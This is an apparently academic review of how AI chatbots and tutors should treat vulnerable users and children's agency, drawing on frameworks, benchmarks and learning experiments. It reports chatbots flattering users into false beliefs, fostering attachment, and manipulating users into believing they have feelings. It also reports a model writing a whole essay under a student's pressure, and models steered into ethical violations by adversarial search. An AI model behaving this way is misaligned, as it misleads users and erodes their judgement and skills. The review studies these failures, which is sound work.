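The conversation is dangerous because of a combination of elements. The same question would be much less worrying if she asked it once, of a tutoring system that closed at nine o'clock. When such a situation is only possible, the right response is to prevent it. When it is developing, the chatbot should adjust its replies, and when harm is imminent, it should interrupt the conversation.

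### How a caring reply does harm

Xu and colleagues describe five kinds of vulnerability situation, and in each a sympathetic reply can do harm in a different way.

In a physical situation, someone's bodily safety is at stake and the typical harm is a delay in getting help. A boy who has hit his head and feels sick may find a chatbot's reply so comforting that he goes to bed instead of telling his parents. The chatbot should drop the soothing tone, tell him plainly that this is urgent and explain how to get help. But people with a long-term illness or disability mostly want practical answers, and it shouldn't give them an emergency script every time they mention their condition.

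When someone is struggling to manage their feelings, a chatbot's small mistakes have large effects. It may reflect a girl's distress back to her without helping her contain it, reassure her so often that she needs more reassurance, or try to cheer her up before acknowledging what happened. It would do better to acknowledge her feelings, keep the exchange fairly short and not claim to be the only one who understands.

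In a cognitive situation, the user risks forming false beliefs, usually because the chatbot agrees with her. If a boy suspects that his classmates are plotting against him and the chatbot develops the idea sympathetically, he is likely to take its agreement as evidence. A fact-checking filter may miss this, because each sentence can be accurate while the overall impression is false. The chatbot should acknowledge that he feels hurt, say that it can't know what the classmates intend, and encourage him to check.

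In an autonomy situation, a decision may stop being the user's own. This can happen quickly, if the chatbot presents one option as the caring thing to do, or slowly, as a girl lets the chatbot settle more and more of her choices until she rarely thinks them through. She may be satisfied with this, so the company can learn little from her satisfaction about whether her decisions are still her own. Sometimes the pressure comes from a controlling boyfriend or relative, and then the chatbot must avoid reinforcing it and keep other options in view.

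Relational situations develop as a user becomes attached. She first finds the chatbot easier than people, then comes to prefer it, and she gets less practice at repairing quarrels. There is no single point at which this goes wrong, and she feels that things are going well, so designers can't wait for her to complain. Xu and colleagues would bar the chatbot from using endearments, claiming a unique bond or making her feel bad for leaving, and would have it direct her towards other people.

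One conversation can involve several kinds of vulnerability. A bereaved teenager in an isolated household may be vulnerable emotionally, in their relationships and in their autonomy. The reply should meet the requirements for all three, starting with the most urgent.

### Principles, steps and guardrails

Seven principles connect the situations to these requirements. Four are familiar from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, justice, and respect for people's own decisions. Xu and colleagues add a broader principle of respect, which includes treating a user's account of herself as evidence rather than a symptom. Another principle is that the system should strengthen her relationships with other people instead of replacing them. The last is extra protection for groups that face higher risks through no choice of their own.

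Autonomy and respect fit an agency-based view at least as well as a vulnerability-based one, so the framework starts from vulnerability but doesn't derive everything from it. It names the most important principles for each situation but leaves many conflicts between them to judgement. A clinician with one patient can work that way, but a company training a model for millions of users has to settle at least the common conflicts in advance, and the framework gives it limited help in doing so.

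In use, the system would pick up cues from the conversation, identify which situations they suggest, weight the principles and adjust its reply. It would escalate if the danger was severe and immediate, and revise its assessment as the conversation changed. Four guardrails limit this process:

- Minimal inference: the system should infer only what it needs in order to reply. It can avoid confirming a paranoid belief without deciding whether the user has a psychiatric illness.
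- No persistent classification: an assessment should expire with the situation that prompted it.
- Contestability: the user can disagree with the assessment, and her disagreement should make a difference.
- Proportionality and reversibility: more intrusive responses need more serious and more immediate danger, and designers should prefer measures they can undo.

The second guardrail is hard to combine with Xu and colleagues' view that a growing attachment is visible only across many conversations, since the system must then keep some record of them. It could store the conversations and delete its conclusion that a girl is becoming dependent, but anyone with the conversations could quickly reach the same conclusion. A company could limit the problem by keeping only a rough measure, such as how many hours she used the chatbot this month, and deleting it after a few weeks. That would reveal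 heavy use but not that she had stopped mentioning her friends.

### Risks that never show in a conversation

Children are a partial exception to the framework. Xu and colleagues think the most important risk for minors is that thousands of ordinary conversations teach them what to expect of a relationship before they can question it. Such conversations contain no cry for help or declaration of love, so a system looking for cues would find none and would have only the child's age as a warning.

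They therefore let age raise the baseline of protection before the conversation begins. Once the system identifies a situation, age can also give certain requirements more weight. A reply that is acceptable with a caveat for an adult may be unacceptable for a child, and the system may be required to suggest seeking help where this would otherwise be optional. But age should not decide the reply by itself or determine whether someone may use the system, so a fourteen-year-old who asks about photosynthesis should just get an answer.

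This exception seems larger than Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If the main danger to children leaves no trace in any conversation, then most of their protection has to come from the baseline, which is a rule for a group. Suppose a company decides that no chatbot for under-sixteens may play a romantic partner. The rule applies to every fourteen-year-old, whatever she says. Xu and colleagues dislike this about group protection, but their own argument about minors supports the rule. They could reply that she can still use the chatbot for everything else. That compromise is sensible, but it means a baseline differs from a gate only in degree. The company also has to know roughly how old she is, and they admit that age checks are imperfect.

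### Evidence for reading situations

Nobody appears to have tested the framework yet. Xu and colleagues argue for it on philosophical grounds and say it requires more than current systems can reliably do. Two other studies are relevant to its assumptions.

*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) supports judging whole conversations. It tested nine language models on 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios about mental health support, using an automated search for ways of continuing each conversation that would lead the model into an ethical violation. All nine models committed violations in scenarios where their first reply had seemed acceptable, so an acceptable first reply is weak evidence about what follows. Because the search was designed to cause failures, the result doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use, or that longer conversations cause them.

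The other study, *Safe for Whom?* (2025), is less encouraging about the framework's assumption that users reveal their situation through what they say and do. People rated the safety of chatbot replies to users in different circumstances. When users were highly vulnerable, raters who didn't know their circumstances scored the replies about 5 out of 7 on average (safe), while raters who did know scored the same replies about 3 (somewhat unsafe). The gap remained when the prompts included details that users said they would disclose, or details that professionals considered relevant to safety. Months of conversation might reveal more than a prompt does, but a system that relied on cues would probably miss many of the people it was meant to protect.

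A company could respond by collecting more information about its users. That might improve the AI's replies, but it would expose vulnerable users in another way.

### The protection paradox

*From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) calls this the protection paradox. The paper's example began when a journalist asked Delfina Martinez Pandiani to analyse a year of videos from a very successful Dutch family channel on YouTube. Parents on such channels film their children's daily lives and earn money from the videos. The journalist wanted evidence for stricter regulation, using software to measure how often the children appeared, which emotions they showed and how often they were partly undressed.

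The researchers would have had to expose the children again to protect them from exposure. Software would have searched thousands of images for their faces and bodies, labelled their feelings and picked out their most intimate moments. It could have labelled a playful scream "high-intensity distress", and a list of bath-time scenes could have led people who would misuse them straight to those scenes.

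The team found that every technical choice reduced one risk but created another. Studying one channel would concentrate attention on a few identifiable children, while studying every Dutch family channel would put many more under surveillance, so they chose four. They decided to record only whether a child appeared in an image, because tracking each child would have meant building a biometric archive of minors. As a result, they couldn't show whether one sibling was working far more than another. They also planned to run the software on their own servers, publish no screenshots and leave out the channels' names.

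They stopped before running the analysis, to reflect on these choices, so the case shows how such harm could arise, not that it did. They identify four ways research can make people more vulnerable. It can increase their exposure, make money or careers out of their data, fix them in a role such as "exploited child", or lead them to change their behaviour to suit the measurement. For instance, parents might coach their children to smile more if regulators started scoring smiles. The researchers think the right decision is sometimes not to use the technology at all.

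The comparison with chatbots isn't exact, because the girl typed her messages herself and the company has to process them to reply. But "lonely, awake at midnight, losing touch with friends" is information she never stated. It could leak, or reach her parents. It would also be very useful for selling her something, since the signs that she needs help are often signs that she is easy to persuade. A system for detecting vulnerability could therefore produce the persuasion profile that Helberger and colleagues warn about.

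Xu's guardrails address some of this. Letting assessments expire and letting users dispute them both protect well, at least in principle, against fixing someone in a role. But a girl can only dispute an assessment she knows about, and reading that the system has classified her as too attached may hurt her. Minimal inference reduces exposure but can't remove it, because the system has to examine her messages to find any cues.

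The guardrails are weaker on the other two dangers. Minimal inference would exclude conclusions drawn purely for marketing, but no guardrail expressly forbids a company from reusing a conclusion it drew to help her for its own profit. The guardrails also don't stop users from adapting. Xu and colleagues point out that people learn which disclosures trigger restrictions under group rules. People could learn the same about cues. A boy who gets a list of helplines whenever he says he is sad may stop saying it.

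The safest protections don't require the company to identify which users are lonely or otherwise vulnerable. It can remove endearments, claims of exclusivity and guilt-inducing goodbyes for every user. Xu and colleagues describe a calm tone and an absence of endearments as responses to a vulnerability that nearly all long-term users share. The claim that everyone is digitally vulnerable is useful here because it supports protections that don't single anyone out. This is a form of uniform restriction, but it removes the features that trap people while still allowing the chatbot to be kind.

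AI systems should still detect some dangers. When someone describes an emergency, the sign of danger is in the message itself, and someone could die if the system ignores it. The case for monitoring is much weaker when the danger develops slowly and the company would have to watch a child for months to see it.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) uses a similar argument against new European rules, warning that extra protection for vulnerable groups reduces privacy. The centre has industry backing, and companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The warning is reasonable where a rule would require companies to profile their users, but it doesn't justify keeping a manipulative feature that they could simply remove.

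### Looking at vulnerability in more than one way

Engineers may also create new vulnerabilities because they understand existing ones too narrowly. In *Three Perspectives on Human Vulnerability*, van Grunsven, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) address this problem in the design of assistive technologies. They distinguish individualist, relationalist and enactivist perspectives, and argue that engineers should be able to use all three. Roughly, the first concerns the person, the second her relationships, and the third how she makes sense of the world by acting in it.

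Suppose a team is designing a speech device for a boy who can't talk. If they consider only the boy, they will work on giving him a large vocabulary and a clear voice. If they also consider his relationships, they might notice that his classmates change the subject before he finishes typing, and that he needs a quick way to say "wait". An enactivist might ask how the device changes what he does all day. If it finishes his sentences for him, he may talk faster but explore less, and begin to say what it suggests.

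The same questions are useful for companion chatbots. A team that considered only a lonely girl's feelings might make the chatbot as comforting as possible. If the team also considered her relationships, it would ask whether she still called her friends. Van Grunsven and colleagues offer a conceptual argument rather than a trial, and they leave open how design teams should divide responsibility for the three perspectives. This matters because a company can easily drop a question before a launch if nobody is responsible for it.

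They also want to bring the perspectives into participatory design, in which a technology's future users help create it. A team could then learn about loneliness from teenagers who had agreed to talk about it, without monitoring those who hadn't. The teenagers who took part would still be disclosing something painful to a company, so the company should ask for no more than it needs and let them withdraw what they said.

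## What an agency grounding asks of AI design

Suppose a tutoring system falsely tells a boy that most of his class has finished revising, and he works harder and passes his exam. On an agency view, he has a complaint even though he is better off, as does the woman whose friend lied to her about a job.

An agency grounding therefore rules out deception and manipulation even when they benefit the user. A chatbot that makes a girl feel guilty until she does her homework manipulates her, even if everything it tells her is accurate, because it bypasses her judgement. It could instead remind her of the deadline and ask when she wants to start.

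AI help should also leave people able to act without it. Adults can waive this requirement. For example, a driver who relies on satellite navigation may not mind forgetting how to read a map. The requirement is stricter for children, because a girl whose chatbot has always written her essays has never had the ability to write them and can't yet judge what it would be worth to her. It still allows a speech device that a child will need all his life, provided that he decides what to say with it.

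AI systems should keep a child's choices open, though no upbringing can keep them all open. Suppose a maths tutor moves a ten-year-old to easier problems after a few bad weeks and never offers her the harder ones again. By fifteen she may find it very hard to catch up enough to study physics, even though nobody decided that she should give it up. The tutor should test her again regularly, and show her and her parents what she is missing.

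A child's control over the system should grow with her competence. Parents might set the hours for an eight-year-old, while a thirteen-year-old chooses when the tutor gives hints and can see what her parents can see. Competence in the subject matters as well as age. A pupil who has shown that she can solve quadratic equations has a good case for asking the tutor to give her the answer. When a pupil who can't solve them asks for the answer, respecting her choice conflicts with building her abilities. The tutor can hold the answer back for now, but it should tell her that it is doing so and not pretend that it can't help.

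### London and Heidari's capability framework

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned similar requirements into a formal model, using Amartya Sen's capability approach. What a person can do depends on her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in. An older woman can read novels if a library stocks them, if she can see and has learned to read, and if a bus runs into town. In the model's notation:

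*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* stands for her resources, *c* for her characteristics, *s* for social conditions and *f* for the way she uses what she has. The result, *b*, is a combination of functionings, Sen's term for the things she does and is. Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of combinations she could reach.

Two smaller sets matter most. *Q*\*, which London and Heidari call her real freedom, contains the combinations that keep her above a minimum on every basic capability, such as health, practical reason and affiliation. *M* contains the lives that are best by her own considered values, meaning that no available alternative is at least as good for all her goals and better for one of them. A woman who cares about her career and her family may have several such lives, because the model doesn't require a single scale for measuring both.

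An AI system's effect on someone is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- It must not empty *Q*\*. She must still have at least one way to live above every minimum.
- For every life in *M*, she must still have an option that is at least as good by her own values.

London and Heidari base the first condition on an interest they think everyone shares in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan. This makes theirs an agency view, close to Griffin's. Both conditions are necessary for an interaction to be permissible, but they aren't sufficient.

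A permissible system may still offer little benefit, as with a smart speaker that lets most people do nothing more than play music without a phone. London and Heidari describe two ways to provide a meaningful benefit, either of which is enough. A system can improve a person's real freedom, as when software plans rescue routes after an earthquake, or it can help them pursue their own life plan. For example, a woman in the early stages of cognitive decline who loves having friends to dinner might use an app that plans the menu and keeps track of the shopping.

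London and Heidari allow paternalism only under strict conditions. A man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. This is justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man lacks a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the hand is a small burden compared with the mistake. They think such cases are rare. Their best examples with AI are restrictions people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages when drunk.

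The model also describes five ways in which an interaction can go wrong:

- Unjustified paternalism: someone restricts a person's options for her own good without meeting all four conditions. A son might install a monitor because he values his mother's safety, although she values her privacy more.
- Coercion: someone threatens to make her options worse unless she complies. A recruitment site that controls most job openings could demand private data from anyone who wants to see them.
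- Deception: someone shapes what she knows so that she chooses what they prefer. Some language models encourage users to believe that they have feelings, which can lead people to confide in them.
- Exploitation: someone gets her to act for another party's material gain, without regard to her own plans or to fairness. A social media platform may profit from holding her attention even if this damages her health.
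- Domination: someone has enough power over her information or circumstances to get the choice they want, whatever she values. Whoever decides what appears in her news feed could use it to build support for a political movement.

Coercion and deception are often means to the other wrongs, and London and Heidari regard unjustified paternalism and exploitation as kinds of domination.

The tutor's lie about revision is a hard test for this model. The boy wanted to pass and still has every option he valued, so the lie may well satisfy both necessary conditions. London and Heidari can still call it unjustified paternalism, because the tutor could have told him the truth. But then the list of wrongs, which includes unjustified paternalism, does more than the two conditions to rule out deception that helps people.

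The model has a larger gap for children. London and Heidari restrict it to competent adults and treat a person's characteristics and values as fixed during the interaction, but an AI system may change both in a child. If a chatbot teaches a girl to prize constant agreement, her best available life will depend on whether we judge it by her earlier values or her new ones, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them. Another problem is that a chatbot that writes her essays leaves her current options intact while depriving her of a skill she would have had in three years.

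### Later capability-based work

Nobody appears to have turned the two conditions into a test of real products, and London and Heidari warn against trying to automate them. Other researchers have also applied the capability approach to AI. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses it to build another general framework, drawing on Sen's contrast between fasting and starving and on Nussbaum's idea of dignity.

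*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) applies Sen's ideas to advice. Advice is only a means, and whether someone can use it depends on her health, the people who have power over her and what is available nearby. People rarely mention these constraints because they live with them every day. If a chatbot tells a girl to talk to her school counsellor and her school doesn't have one, the advice formally respects her choices but doesn't add to what she can do.

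*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes giving AI agents the goal of preserving people's power to act. It uses a mathematical measure called empowerment, roughly how much difference a person's choice of action can make to what happens next. Someone with four buttons that open four different doors has two bits of empowerment, but she has none if all four open the same door. The paper argues that, in simplified situations, an agent with such a goal would avoid irreversible changes and follow orders. This goal fits the requirement to keep choices open, but counting possible outcomes doesn't show which ones matter to the person. Feinberg's right to an open future has the same problem.

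### Designing for children's agency

In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Jun Zhao, who founded the Child-Centred AI Design Lab at Oxford, argues that policymakers rely too much on protection, which can leave children with less say. Fairness and transparency also depend on agency, because a child can't demand fairness from a system she has no way to question or use a company's disclosures if she can't interpret them. Zhao warns against assuming that children have little agency, which holds back their development, or that they have as much as adults, which ignores their vulnerability.

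Zhao reports that designers already support children's autonomy in four ways. They explain abstract ideas through familiar situations, nudge children towards certain behaviour, let them learn from peers, and give them temporary support that builds on what they can already do. Nudging fits awkwardly with the other three because it steers a child by arranging her options. A bedtime reminder that she can see and change seems compatible with her agency, but a hidden "continue" button does not.

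Zhao's main complaint is that these methods mostly prepare children to act alone. Children also act through an adult who has the knowledge or power they lack, or together with friends and family. One proposal is to replace "likes" on social platforms with responses such as "I relate" or "That's thoughtful", so that teenagers can give each other recognition without counting it. Another is to make asking for help visible, voluntary and configurable. A girl could decide on a good day that, if she is ever in trouble, the chatbot should suggest calling her aunt. This uses a child's agency better than asking her to resist a persuasive product by willpower. Zhao doesn't report a trial of either idea, and teenagers might start counting the new responses too.

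### How researchers measure support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours. One model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting for faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the model needs | 24.2% |
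| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the direct answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

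These models are now old, but the results show that support for agency doesn't necessarily improve as models become more capable. On social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, while its later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. The scoring model's ratings matched their average rating moderately well, and more closely than individual raters' scores matched one another, so people differ a good deal about what supports agency.

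The tests use single English messages written by a model. The learning test is also easier than it sounds, because the simulated pupil asks not to be given the answer, so a model that gives it fails to follow her instruction. A pupil who wants the chatbot to write her essay is a much harder case.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. A language model rated the severity, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

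Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some people asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, sent them, and came back saying things like "it wasn't me".

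Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems more often than to others. Ratings were lower when users showed signs, usually regret, of having acted against their own values. But ratings stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. User satisfaction is a poor measure of agency because it falls only when people notice what has happened. In a sample of user feedback, these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't say why. They studied only one company's product, and they looked at one conversation at a time, so they would have missed most slow changes.

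Some researchers instead measure who is in charge. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied a five-level scale to about 250,000 conversations and found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. In 18%, the AI did the task with little or no human input. These results are only mildly reassuring, because a pupil can give the instructions while the chatbot writes every sentence. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final say over whether to use something an AI has produced doesn't by itself give a person control over what it does.

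The newest of these measures, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, compares teenagers with adults. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) adapted criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, and wrote matching teenage and adult versions of each scenario. They then ran 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models. Models showed the desired behaviour in 69% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53%. On learning and skills, the figures were 46% and 16%. In one conversation, a student with a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and described it as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, which upheld academic honesty but did not protect the student's learning.

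On average, models did slightly better with teenagers than with adults. But they were 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps for a teenager to try alone, and 10 points less likely to encourage reflection on the teenager's own reasoning. Each criterion had only three scenarios, run on ten models for each age group, so a ten-point gap is three conversations out of thirty. Reviewers also rated 71% of a sample of the simulated users as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

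None of these studies measures whether people can still do things without the AI. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this by comparing people with and without the AI's help, and by tracking whether they become more or less able to act alone over time. This would test the second requirement directly, but it takes months and needs real people.

### Whether these measures fit a child

Sharma and colleagues measure distortion against a person's own values, meaning deep principles that consistently guide her judgements. A thirteen-year-old has some of these, but she may drop other values within a year. If she asks a chatbot whether her friend was wrong to cancel, she may be letting it judge for her or learning how to judge for herself, and the transcript may look the same either way.

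They also exclude most loss of skill. In their view, someone who uses GPS instead of navigating by the stars hasn't lost any power that matters, unless she needed the skill to perceive the world accurately or act on her values. That is reasonable for adults, who mostly have the important skills already. But a child may learn what she thinks by writing an argument or settling a quarrel, so the exception for necessary skills could cover much of what she does with a chatbot.

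Finally, they accept that children appropriately defer to their parents. Frequent deference is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with a child, and a better measure would be whether she defers less over time. At thirteen she should be deciding more for herself than she did at eleven, and should be able to explain why. Another measure could be whether she still gets advice from several people. These measures don't require anyone to decide in advance what her real values are, although someone still has to decide which abilities are worth having.

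### Russell on enfeeblement and Rousse's reply

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the same worry about society as a whole in *Human Compatible* (2019). As Rousse (2026) recounts in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Russell fears that as machines take over more work, people will gradually lose the knowledge they need to run their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell calls this human enfeeblement. He thinks technology alone can't prevent it and wants a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability.

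Rousse, a philosopher, agrees that this is a danger but thinks the deeper loss would be the capacity to care. By care he means that people, projects and events matter to a person, so that she gets involved with them, rather than affection or looking after someone. Someone could keep all her skills and have nothing she wanted to use them for. Rousse also argues that people form values by noticing what matters, putting it into words and acting on it with others, so values don't exist ready-made for an AI system to discover and satisfy. He divides the capacity to care into four skills, which people keep only by practising them, and each raises a question for designers.

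Receptivity is the ability to be struck by something one wasn't looking for. The design question is whether a system widens or narrows it. If a system plays a girl only songs that match her past choices, she may never hear the cello piece that would have made her want to learn the instrument.

The next skill is articulation, which means putting a vague sense that something is wrong into words one can share. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise and organise against mistreatment they had experienced at work. Designers should ask whether the system helps users do this or does it for them. If a girl feels uneasy about a friendship, a chatbot could ask what happened just before the feeling started. If it instead writes a polished message to the friend, she may send it without finding out what bothered her.

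People also need to make commitments without knowing how things will turn out or how they themselves will change. A system can help by clarifying what is at stake, but it takes over the commitment if it recommends the "best" option. A boy choosing between the school play and the swimming team can learn more from a list of what each would involve than from a score out of a hundred. Rousse adds that people sometimes need to give up a commitment, so a system shouldn't hold them to what they said last year.

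Rousse calls the last skill conscientious coordination. People take care of shared concerns by making requests and promises, judging how things are going and repairing what goes wrong. Designers should ask whether the system strengthens these practices or bypasses them. If an AI agent sends a girl's apologies to her band whenever she misses practice, she doesn't learn to face people she has let down.

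Rousse argues from philosophy and offers no evidence that removing difficulties makes people care less. Some difficulties only get in the way. A dyslexic boy who dictates rough thoughts for a chatbot to tidy up may say what he means for the first time.

Rousse's account is mostly a fuller version of the agency view. Griffin's normative agent needs some ideas about what makes a life better, and Rousse describes how people come to have them. He also relies on Frankfurt's point that people care which of their desires move them. He still needs agency because he accepts that care is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel also care about their business. He therefore adds that ethical care must respect autonomy and accountability and avoid domination, requirements that agency theorists already defend.

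The two views conflict when an adult freely chooses convenience. Suppose a widower lets an AI agent handle his letters, shopping and appointments so that he can spend his days in the garden. He gets less practice at coordinating with people, and Rousse would want designers to preserve some of that practice. An agency theorist would say this is his decision. Making the agent less helpful for his own good would also fail London and Heidari's test for paternalism, because he knows what he is doing and the company could tell him its concerns. Designers could offer him a version that preserves some of the practice, but they shouldn't impose it.

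There is less conflict with children, since an agency theorist also wants them to practise these skills. Rousse's account also helps with a child too young to have a conception of a worthwhile life. A four-year-old can be devoted to the snails in her garden. If a tablet entertains her so well that she stops going outside, she loses something that already matters to her, regardless of how it affects the adult she will become.

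## What studies show about AI's effects on children and other learners

Researchers have mostly studied AI's effects on secondary-school pupils, university students and older adults, usually for between an hour and a few months. No study appears to have tested whether a tablet can make a four-year-old lose interest in something she was curious about. The existing results still matter to both views, because each relies on a claim about what AI does to people. On the vulnerability view, companies should prevent harmful dependence, which assumes that their products can cause it. On the agency view, they should protect people's abilities, which assumes that AI can build or weaken those abilities.

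### Good practice, worse exams

The best-known experiment on learning took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in PNAS, compared three ways of practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers, and the third had no AI. Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven took part in four ninety-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the curriculum, according to PsyPost's *unrestricted generative ai harms high school math learning*.

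During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor version. On an exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. The tutor version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students without AI, despite their much higher practice grades. Practice grades are therefore a very poor measure of what a student has learned.

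Because the experiment was randomised, the chatbot probably caused the lower exam grades. The students learned less from four sessions than they would have otherwise, but they didn't lose mathematics they already knew, and they could presumably catch up. They are more like the girl whose chatbot has always written her essays than the driver who forgets how to read a map.

The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the tutor version helped, since that version both withheld answers and used teachers' hints. A later trial by Cao and colleagues, with 199 American college students, suggests that withholding answers isn't always better. Students who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints, according to a review of this research for Stanford University by Walker, Fesler and colleagues.

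### What students do with the time they save

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only students in randomly chosen rooms could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

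Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the test than the comparison group, or 0.28 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary. A gain of that size would put an average student ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. This second result is less certain, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect.

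The chatbot logs showed that 61% of AI users used it only for help with their work, mostly for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. Graders rated the second group's essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote without help, the advantage was gone. This fits the agency view well, but the second group probably had fewer than ten students. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic.

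The time limit may explain part of the difference from the Turkish result. Students in the Middlebury experiment had the same 35 minutes with or without AI, and those with AI spent more of that time reading and searching. At home, a student can use AI to finish early. In a trial by Barcaui that Walker and colleagues describe, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or ordinary study materials. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours on it, and the other group reported 5.8 hours. On a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had used ordinary materials scored higher.

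Something similar may happen among schoolchildren. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary students, in which most of the loss in exam scores came from the AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students scored just as well. This is a correlation, because the students chose how quickly to work.

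### Evidence from everyday use

Experiments show what happens when researchers give students a chatbot, but not how children use one in everyday life. To study this, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform. They compared text problems, which pupils can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph-based problems, which are harder to paste. Most other changes in schools would have affected both kinds, so if pupils' behaviour changed only on the text problems after ChatGPT's release, AI is a likely reason.

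After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to text problems fell by about a quarter relative to graph problems. A student who would have got 80% right would instead get about 75%. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. The analysis isn't a randomised trial, and no record shows which students used a chatbot, but it covers 3.2 million interactions in real schoolwork.

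The records go down to fifth grade, when children are about ten, but Walker and colleagues mention the drop in study time only for older students. That may be because younger children used chatbots less. Either way, a result from sixteen-year-olds can't safely be generalized to younger children. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Harvard guide to the research that contains a similar warning that AI's effects can depend on a child's age and the skill they are developing.

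AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but once it was taken away they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people come to expect immediate answers. A lasting effect would be serious, because persistence matters for almost everything a child learns. But the trials measured what happened shortly after the help stopped, and people might recover their patience within a day.

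### Trials in schools

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the AI Hub for Education's Stanford review by Walker and colleagues, is the most careful summary of this research. The hub had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June 2026, but only 52 met the reviewers' standard for testing cause and effect. Forty-two of these examined tools for students, many of them at universities. Schwartz's Education Week article on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), noted that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats.

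Some summaries are more favourable but less reliable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 found benefits, but the auditors found serious flaws in this literature. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments themselves and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. That average combines different ages, tools and comparisons, so it can't predict how a particular AI tutor will affect a particular child.

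The review includes several larger trials with pupils about as old as the thirteen-year-old who confides in her chatbot. Oreopoulos, Chung, Kreijkes and Google's LearnLM team led four of them.

| Trial | Pupils | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | 6,997 in grades 6 to 8 in the United States | A mathematics platform with or without an AI tutor | No overall improvement on a delayed test |
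| LearnLM Team and Fab AI | 1,423 in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone | Lessons with AI, pair work and class discussion, or standard lessons | Mathematics scores 0.26 SD higher |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 high-school students in Taiwan | The same AI tutor with practice adapted to the student or in a fixed order | Scores without AI 0.15 SD higher with adapted practice |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | 344 aged 14 and 15 in England | A chatbot, note-taking, or both | Better understanding and recall with note-taking, alone or combined |

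The American trial is the largest, and its result is close to zero. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions. It helped on one practised question when pupils had to get three answers right in a row before moving on, but even then it didn't raise their broader scores.

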